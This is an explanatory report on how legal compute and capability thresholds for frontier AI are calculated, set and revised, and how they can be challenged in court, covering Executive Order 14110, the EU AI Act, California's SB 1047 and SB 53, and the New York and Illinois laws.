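# How a regulator's capability threshold for frontier AI is set, revised and challenged in court

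## What a threshold for frontier AI measures and who draws it

A threshold for frontier AI is the legal test that determines which artificial intelligence systems bring special duties on their developers. "Frontier" usually means the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developer of a covered system, meaning one that meets the threshold, may have to notify a government, test the system for dangerous abilities or guard it against theft. What the threshold measures and who can change it therefore affect which developers have these duties.

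*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". Whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity comes under closer scrutiny than whoever does not. Such rules are common in other fields of law. American banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets face heightened supervision by the Federal Reserve, and the accessible parts of a children's product may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead. Every such rule gives up some accuracy, because risk rises gradually while the legal requirements change at a single value. A bank with $249 billion in assets is hardly safer than one with $251 billion, but only the larger bank faces the heightened supervision.

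For AI, the same authors distinguish four kinds of measure: facts about the developer, such as its headcount; the resources used to build the model; the properties of the finished model; and its impact, such as the number of people who use it. They advise against the first because small companies can build very influential models. Legislators have mostly chosen the second, measuring the amount of computation used in training. The main alternative is to measure what the finished model can do.

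### Counting training compute

Training a language model means feeding it text in small pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its peak of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. About 10,000 of these chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American laws.

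Developers can estimate the figure without watching any chips. The usual formula for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

and it goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, so four more. That gives six operations per parameter for every token.

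For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the same formula to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the threshold.

When a total is this close to the threshold, it begins to matter that the formula omits most of the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of that computation to the rest is roughly the length of the passage in tokens divided by twelve times the network's width (the number of values the network uses to represent each token). If the model in the example were 16,000 wide and its developer trained it on passages of 8,000 tokens, the omitted computation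 would add about 4 percent, bringing the total almost exactly to 10^26.

The model's design matters more. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so researchers count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* and *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) do. If the example model had activated 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would have been 9.6 × 10^24, a tenth as much.

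A model's compute total also depends on which phases of training count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest phase, because later refinement usually added about 1 percent to the compute, and about 14 percent in the largest language-model case they knew of. These figures date from 2024 and may not hold for models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for that phase separately and includes what is used to produce the answers. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act say that developers of the most powerful models should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training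 data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers do not have to count compute used for safety tests or for failed experiments whose results they discard. The example model would reach 10^26 with about 4 percent more compute, so its legal status could depend on whether later phases count.

The Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. With either method, it asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. A 30 percent margin around 9.6 × 10^25 runs from 6.7 × 10^25 to about 1.25 × 10^26. The Commission wrote its guidance for a threshold of 10^25, but if a regulator allowed the same margin at 10^26, honest estimates for the same model could fall on either side of the threshold. Few models will be that close to it, and the method is accurate enough for the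 rest.

### Measuring capability instead

A capability threshold is based on what an AI system can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes such thresholds as capabilities, fixed in advance, at which further safety measures become necessary. AI companies had them before regulators did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy with thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. To put one in law, a regulator would have to choose the tests, set the score that meets the threshold, and decide who runs the tests and under what conditions.

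The reason to go to this trouble is that compute is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler point out that none of these links is tight, and conclude that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk". The link between compute and loss is the best measured. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute, optimally allocated, lowers loss by about 11 percent, but that figure is little help in judging whether a model has learned to break into a computer. A test of hacking ability measures that skill directly, but not the risk, which also depends on who can get hold of the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues consider thresholds set directly on the likelihood and severity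 of harm, but find present estimates of both too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

Companies plan large training runs in detail and can state how much compute they will use before they begin, but they can't test a model until it exists. This makes compute more useful for duties that apply during training. A rule that a developer must protect a model from theft while training it is of little use if the developer learns only afterwards that the rule applied.

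It is less clear whether compute or capability thresholds are harder to manipulate. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without removing the ability. But better algorithms reach a given capability with less compute, and by estimates Heim and Koessler cite, improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. For capability thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to reproduce test results, but leave open which tests deserve trust.

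*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws rely on compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems early. Heim and Koessler would keep compute as a first filter and use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic about compute thresholds and say they should not be used alone, but also accept them as a filter. However, if a law requires capability tests only for models above the compute threshold, dangerous models below it will not be tested.

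### Lines that catch too much or too little

That gap is called under-inclusion, which means the rule leaves out systems that pose the risk it is meant to address. The opposite error is over-inclusion, where the rule covers systems that do not pose the risk. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" because developers of harmless models must pay for audits and reports.

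Suppose one developer spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model that turns out mediocre, and another spends 3 × 10^25 on a model that learns from a stronger model's output (distillation) and becomes very good at finding security holes. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the first model and misses the second. Lowering it to 10^25 covers the second, but also the first and many others. Moving a compute threshold mostly exchanges one error for the other. A capability test that works could classify both models correctly. But a test is under-inclusive if it fails to draw out what a model can do, and over-inclusive if it counts harmless textbook knowledge toward the threshold.

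Both errors grow over time. As algorithms improve, dangerous models may appear below a fixed compute line. As computing gets cheaper, smaller developers cross it. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, and cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles roughly every two years. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the line and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, so somebody has to weigh the two trends, and do so again as they continue.

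### Who draws the line

A legislature can write the threshold into a statute, or it can state the statute's purpose and delegate the definition to an agency. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in the *New York University Law Review*, quote the US Supreme Court's remark that some statutes "expressly delegate" to an agency the power to give meaning to a particular term. California voters can also enact statutes, as the California Office of Administrative Law explains in *What is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)?*. Initiative 25-0034, a ballot proposal withdrawn in 2026, would have used that route to have a commission define the threshold. According to the SCOCAblog essay *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine*, a California statute delegates too much if it leaves the fundamental policy decisions to the agency, gives it no adequate standards, or lacks safeguards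 against arbitrary rules and favoritism. These limits still allow broad delegation. In *Gerawan Farming, Inc. v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), which Justia summarizes, the state's Supreme Court upheld a law that let a mediator's report fix the terms of a labor contract.

The agency then makes its definition binding through rulemaking, the procedure for adopting regulations. In California, the Administrative Procedure Act (the California APA) governs rulemaking, and the Office of Administrative Law describes the steps in *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* The agency publishes a notice, the proposed text, and a statement of reasons that identifies the facts it relies on. The public has at least 45 days to comment. If the agency then makes a substantial change that people could have foreseen from the notice, it must allow at least 15 more days for comment. It must answer each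 relevant comment by changing the text or explaining why it did not, and it must finish within a year of the notice. The Office then has up to 30 working days to review the file. Among other things, it checks for "necessity", which Government Code section 11349 (as reproduced by Public.Law) defines as a showing in the record, by substantial evidence, that the regulation is needed. This evidence can include facts, studies and expert opinion. Approved regulations generally take effect on one of four dates in the year.

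Any interested person may ask a California superior court to rule on whether a regulation that sets a threshold is valid, under section 11350 of the Government Code, which Counsel Stack and FindLaw both reproduce. The court may strike the regulation down if the agency substantially failed to follow the procedure, or if substantial evidence does not support the agency's finding that the regulation was reasonably necessary. The court is not supposed to choose a better threshold, because the Legislature stated in the California APA that no court "should substitute its judgment for that of the rulemaking agency" on a regulation's substance, as Ballotpedia quotes in *California Administrative Procedure Act*. Federal courts make a similar distinction when they review federal agencies. Since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves whether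 an agency has stayed within its statutory authority. Where a statute lets the agency choose a policy, they ask only whether the choice was arbitrary or capricious, a more lenient test, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations of Law*. A developer that disputes a threshold can thus argue that the agency had no power to set it or set it without good reason, but courts will usually defer more to the agency on the second point.

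## 2023 to 2024: the first compute lines and their fallback rules

Three early instruments used compute thresholds for general-purpose AI: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023), the EU's AI Act (2024) and California's Senate Bill 1047 (2024). Such thresholds go out of date, and the final version of each instrument named a public body that could change the threshold. Each also had a fallback rule that set the threshold until that body acted.

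### Executive Order 14110

The operative text, in the Federal Register (2023), required companies developing dual-use foundation models (broadly, general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security) to report to the federal government. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models' weights (the trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

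Section 4.2(b) let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and clusters these duties covered. After consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary had to define a "set of technical conditions" and update it regularly as needed. The section set no deadline or criteria for the first definition. The conditions did not have to be about compute, so Commerce could arguably have replaced the compute threshold with a capability test.

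Until Commerce defined the conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the interim threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A university laboratory could roughly reach that by running ten A100 chips at full speed for a year. The section gives no reason for the difference, but a specialized biology model could plausibly help someone design a pathogen even if it were far smaller than a frontier language model.

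The interim threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines located in one data center and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Running at that maximum, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 40 percent of the maximum, it would take about a month.

Section 4.2(c) had a similar fallback. Commerce was to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. It was also to set the technical conditions for deciding which models had this potential. Until it did, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the size just described. Compute was an explicit but rather loose proxy for capability. Because the machines had to be in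 a single data center, a developer who split the same training run between two sites might have avoided the interim definition.

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for the reporting duties in section 4.2(a). It would have kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations, required quarterly reports, and raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the order's only general threshold for models was the interim one, which lasted a little under fifteen months.

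In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers that the order at least showed that compute reporting was administratively workable. Ansari also notes that the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report. The reports might therefore have been inaccurate if a company had wanted to mislead the government.

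### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

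Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The legal test is capability, and compute is only evidence of it. Under the executive order's fallback for models, by contrast, exceeding its compute threshold was enough to trigger the duties, whatever the model could do.

Article 52 lets a developer contest the presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit substantiated arguments that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects them, the model is still treated as posing systemic risk. The developer of an expensive but mediocre model can therefore seek an exemption, though the word "exceptionally" suggests that the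 Commission need not grant it often.

Designation works in the other direction, for models that the compute threshold misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it decides by the criteria in Annex XIII. These include:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
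- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- the number of users, with a presumption of high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could enter the group by designation. After six months, its developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new and detailed reasons. Rebuttal and designation address over-inclusion and under-inclusion, but each case requires its own decision. A developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP also can't be certain from the compute figure alone that the model will stay outside the group.

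The Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, a measure by which it amends non-essential parts of an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. It names two developments that might make a change necessary, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. It gives no guidance on how to weigh them, although they would move the number in opposite directions, and sets no timetable for reviewing them.

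Ansari notes that there is no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26 with periodic review. The case for review rests on the growth of frontier training compute, which Ansari says doubles about every six months. At that pace compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a single increase from 10^25 to 10^26 would offset less than two years of growth. This growth rate supports regular revision more than it supports any particular threshold.

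The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). Two months later, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10^25 FLOP threshold as in force.

### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of "covered models" to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down. The definition of a covered model changed several times before the Legislature passed the bill in August, as did the rules on who could revise that definition.

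| Text (2024) | Covered models | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Only the Legislature |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | Only the Legislature |
| July 3 | As in June, plus models fine-tuned from a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Frontier Model Division, for the compute figures |
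| August (final) | As in July, but the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million | Government Operations Agency, for the compute figures, with a board's approval |

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was first called, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered models that performed similarly on common benchmarks, and models that scored lower on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. Read literally, "in 2024" could have limited the compute threshold to models trained that year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* explains that the phrase was left in by mistake and that Wiener agreed to remove it. By May the year appeared instead in the performance test, which covered any model that could reasonably be expected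 to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would have.

This wording would have kept the definition up to date without any regulator. Suppose that by 2026 better algorithms let a developer match the 2024 standard with 2 × 10^25 operations. That model would have met the definition with a fifth of 10^26 operations. But the standard was difficult to apply, because developers might have had to compare their plans with a model that nobody had trained. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the most advanced models of June 2024 at roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations.

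Critics feared that the performance test would eventually cover smaller models and that many models would soon exceed 10^26 operations anyway, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In the June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), Wiener dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost test, adjusted yearly for inflation from 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this the "big change that severely weakens" the bill. The bill now covered a model only if it met both the compute and cost tests, whereas meeting either the compute or performance test had previously been enough. An efficient model with dangerous abilities could meet neither of the new tests and so not be covered.

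The June 5 text still gave no agency power over the definition. A new Frontier Model Division could only publish guidance on whether a model was covered. The Assembly committee changed that two weeks later, and its analysis gives reasons for either lowering or raising the compute threshold. With better training data and designs, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of catastrophic harm. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, and testing them rigorously would make little sense once developers had models a thousand times larger. Leaving the threshold unchanged in that case could overwhelm the Division.

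The committee was more worried about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Under the bill, whoever fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for it. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible. The committee compared the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI had trained GPT-4, according to a leaked and possibly unreliable report, with the 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, that OpenAI said can begin to change a model's behavior. The first figure is 65 million times the second. So somebody might make a safe model dangerous with a tiny fraction of the computation that would shift responsibility to them. The committee wanted a regulator to be able to set a better number as evidence came in, and did not propose one itself.

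At the same time, the committee removed an exemption that had worked somewhat like the EU's rebuttal. Under the June 5 text, a developer could avoid most duties for a covered model by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it had reasonable assurance the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer made this determination itself, whereas in the EU the Commission decides. Without the exemption, the duties applied to any model that exceeded both the compute and the cost threshold.

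#### What the updater could and could not change

The July text of SB 1047 made the Frontier Model Division responsible for updating the definition by regulation. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that Wiener removed the Division from the bill in August in response to concerns about overhead and gave the power to revise the compute threshold to the existing Government Operations Agency. A Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, remained to oversee it.

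Under the final text the California Legislature passed, the agency had to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The regulations would have set two compute thresholds, one for initial training and one for fine-tuning, and neither could take effect without the Board's approval. The new thresholds had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to cover models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The agency also had to consider federal thresholds, the views of interested groups, and how much compute had gone into covered models already identified as likely to cause such harm. This last factor included only models above the existing threshold, so the agency would have had to consider evidence about a dangerous smaller model some other way, for instance through the scientific literature.

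The California agency could not replace compute with a capability test. Inside Global Tech notes that it could adjust the compute threshold, as could the regulator under the executive order, but that it could not change the dollar amount in the cost tests. The Assembly committee had already recognized that if the price of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models turned out to be dangerous, the Legislature would have to amend the law.

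By Heim and Koessler's estimates, this could have happened quickly. At their figure of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same sum would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP by 2027. The bill would have used average cloud prices, which may well be higher than their estimate, and that would delay the effect but not reverse it. Once $100 million bought more than 10^26 FLOP, the cost test would have determined which models were covered. The agency could then have removed some models by raising the compute threshold far enough, but it could not have added any by lowering it.

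The bill also required the agency to adopt a regulation before January 1, 2027. If the agency missed that deadline, the original definition would have stayed in effect until it adopted one, so the state would still have had a threshold.

#### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and much of his explanation concerns the threshold. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described a choice between regulating by cost and computation and regulating by a system's actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a framework that was based on evidence about how AI capabilities develop and could "keep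 pace with the technology itself".

The objection about smaller models is strong against the final text, because the $100 million test excluded them and the agency could not change that. But the test was there because critics had feared that the bill would cover smaller models. Even the earlier performance test was about general capability, so it could have missed a narrow model that was good only at designing pathogens. The complaint about keeping pace is harder to assess, since Newsom did not mention the yearly updates, which would have let California adjust the compute figure but not the kind of evidence that counted.

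### Who could replace the fallback, and when it ended

None of the three fallbacks had an expiry date. Commerce could have replaced the executive order's interim threshold with almost any technical conditions, but the threshold would have stayed in force until Commerce did so or the order ended. In the EU, the 10^25 threshold applies until the Commission amends it and neither Parliament nor the Council objects. The Commission's power to amend it runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body objects, but the threshold would remain even if that power lapsed. SB 1047's original definition would have continued until the Government Operations Agency adopted new compute figures and the Board approved them.

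An open-ended fallback protects the public from a period with no threshold. It also reduces the pressure on the regulator to revise the threshold, because the old number stays in force during any delay, and a developer who prefers that number has a reason to encourage delay. Later California measures took different approaches. SB 53, enacted in 2025, leaves revision to the Legislature, and Initiative 25-0034 would have used a 150-day interim threshold.

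The executive order's interim threshold applied until Commerce had defined the conditions, and SB 1047's applied until the agency had adopted a regulation. Neither American text specifies what happens if a court then strikes down the regulator's new threshold. The old number might return, or there might be no threshold until the regulator tried again. In the EU, the original number would presumably apply again if a court annulled the measure that had amended it, because that number is in the Act itself.

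## 2025 to 2026: statutes that leave revision to the legislature

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in late 2025, and Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in mid-2026. All three now use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. California considered letting an official revise its definition by regulation but decided against it, so a change there requires another statute.

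### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 (as reproduced by Counsel Stack) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. Executive Order 14110 had set a separate, much lower threshold for such models.

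The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If pre-training takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning another 5 × 10^24, the total is 1.01 × 10^26 and the law covers the model, although neither phase reaches the threshold alone. The definition does not mention compute used to generate training data, which the European Commission's guidelines count. It also does not mention distillation, so a developer who spends 3 × 10^25 operations training a small model on a larger model's output can argue that the larger model's compute is irrelevant.

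Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. Because intention is enough, the law can apply to a developer before its training run passes that threshold. A company that adapts someone else's model is a frontier developer only if it meets the compute requirement itself. Suppose a startup downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22. The result is arguably still a frontier model, since the original run counts, but the startup is not a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have made the startup responsible once its fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under SB 53 the equivalent threshold is in effect 10^26 operations.

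The law then divides frontier developers by revenue, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize their risk assessments, including those for models they use only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

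SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. But revenue is a fact about the developer, and Bommasani and colleagues advise against using such facts as thresholds. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties.

### How the Attorney General lost the power to revise

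An earlier version of the bill would have let California's Attorney General change part of the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written in July, describes a "large developer" as one that met both the compute threshold and a revenue threshold of $100 million. The Attorney General's power over that definition could therefore have extended to both thresholds.

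By September 2025, legislators had replaced the Attorney General's power to issue regulations with an annual report to the Legislature by the Department of Technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among many changes made to address opposition concerns. Legislators had also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

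The committee does not say which objection led to this change. One plausible worry is that the Attorney General also enforces the law, and so would have helped decide both whom it covered and whom to sue. Another is that the office consists largely of lawyers, who may lack the technical expertise. Moving the task to the Department of Technology addresses the first worry better than the second. The committee notes that the department's existing job is to approve and oversee the state's own information technology projects, and that is a different task from judging how much compute makes a model dangerous.

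### The annual review

Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, quoted by the California Department of Technology in its call for comments, requires the department to report by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. It must recommend whether and how to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law or guidance;
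- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will apply to them;
- how complicated it is to determine who is covered;
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The third and fourth factors favor compute, because developers can calculate it before training starts and a single number is simpler than a set of tests. The fifth favors it less, because outsiders have to estimate compute or rely on the developer's figure, while they can sometimes repeat a capability test. So the department could propose adding a capability test, though the factors make it harder to justify replacing compute altogether.

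The five factors do not include danger, though the department must consider evidence relevant to the law's purposes, which include managing catastrophic risk. The stated aim for the first definition is to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which depends on how a model compares with others at the time. If a model two years behind the best could help someone build a biological weapon, the risk would be a reason to cover it, but doing so would go against the stated aim. SB 1047 directed its regulator to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, which was a clearer instruction but perhaps harder to carry out.

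The department asked for public comments on each definition by the end of May 2026. It had filed no report as of August 2026, according to the State of California's register entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which lists due dates as late as 2039.

The Legislature does not have to vote on the department's recommendations. Ordinary California statutes take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so a statute based on a report delivered at the end of 2026 would usually change the threshold no earlier than January 2028. The Legislature can make an urgent statute effective immediately, but only by a two-thirds vote.

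This delay is long by the standards of the field. The Reason Foundation, which likes the law's narrow scope, warns in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so the law will need repeated updates. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 3 × 10^25 by January 2028. Estimates for language models generally put the doubling time below 16 months, so the figure could be much lower.

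Newsom has meanwhile moved to strengthen the duties. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed in September, he asked the Government Operations Agency for recommendations on at least four subjects: stationing independent verifiers inside AI laboratories, having outsiders verify companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. The definition of a frontier model was not one of the four. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the resulting proposals, which include state safety standards for all AI companies, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. If the Legislature attaches duties like these to the present definition, errors in it will have more serious consequences. The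 developer of a harmless model that was wrongly covered would face audits, whereas today it mostly has to publish a report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's original definition combined a compute threshold similar to California's with a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and it also covered distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost minimum and the distillation provision and adopted California's language.

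One of the two removals broadens the law's coverage, and the other narrows it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $84 million. The original cost minimum would have excluded that model, but the amended law covers it. Like the cost test in SB 1047, the minimum would have excluded more such models as computing got cheaper. However, the amended definition no longer includes a model made by distilling a frontier model with 3 × 10^25 operations of training, which the original law could have covered.

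New York made these changes within months of enacting the law, so a legislature can move quickly, but New York was copying wording that California had already negotiated. If a new training method made smaller models dangerous, legislators would need technical findings before lowering the threshold, and developers would probably dispute those findings.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that New York's law also provides for an oversight office. An ordinary rulemaking power does not let an agency change a number the legislature has enacted, so unless the statute expressly allows it, the office could clarify how to count operations but could not replace 10^26 with another figure. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts the EU's power to amend its threshold with California's annual reassessment, and mentions no provision for updating the threshold in New York or Illinois.

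Illinois, which acted last, based its law on the other two, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Its definition matches California's, and its main addition is an audit requirement. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws appear to be coordinated and share the same scope and definitions.

Shared definitions let developers work out their status once instead of three times, but they also make each state more reluctant to change its own. If California lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25 on the department's advice, a developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 would have duties in California but not in the other two states until their legislatures followed. Even if a yearly review gave a state good reason to revise its number, this mismatch could be an equally practical reason to keep it.

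### Should an agency be able to change the definition?

In April 2025, several months before SB 53 passed, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They were commenting, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), on a draft of the report by Bommasani and colleagues. They expected any fixed number to become obsolete by default, through over-inclusion, under-inclusion or both.

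They add that the final version of SB 1047 had no updating provision apart from adjustment for inflation, but they overlook the yearly regulations that would have updated its definition, as the bill summary on LegiPlex confirms. Critics made the better complaint that the threshold could not be updated to include measures other than those in the bill (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025).

Arnold and Bernardo identify three objections to updating. Companies may be unable to plan if the definition can change unexpectedly. An agency may extend a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots, or multiply the number of regulated models many times over. And a state agency may not know enough to do the job well. Their answers are mostly procedural:

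- reviews at predictable intervals, with notice and public comment;
- a purpose clause that limits updates to, for example, the most advanced models or those that materially increase a named harm;
- a competent agency with enough staff, data and outside expertise, which can also act between reviews when necessary.

California adopted much of this list. SB 53 has yearly reviews, written criteria, public input and a stated aim for each definition. These safeguards were meant to make it safe for an agency to change the definitions, but the Legislature did not give an agency that power. This protects developers from unexpected regulations, but it also means no official can revise a definition when a new model calls for it. The third objection still applies, because poor technical advice is also a problem when the Legislature receives it.

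Predictability is probably the best argument for the legislature's control. A company can plan a data center or a training run two years ahead with more confidence if the threshold is in a statute. However, a department could meet much of this concern by delaying the effective dates of its revisions, and legislatures also create uncertainty, as the amendments in New York show. Accountability is harder to provide through procedure. Moving a threshold by a factor of ten can change which companies the law regulates, and voters can more easily hold elected legislators responsible for that choice than a department's staff.

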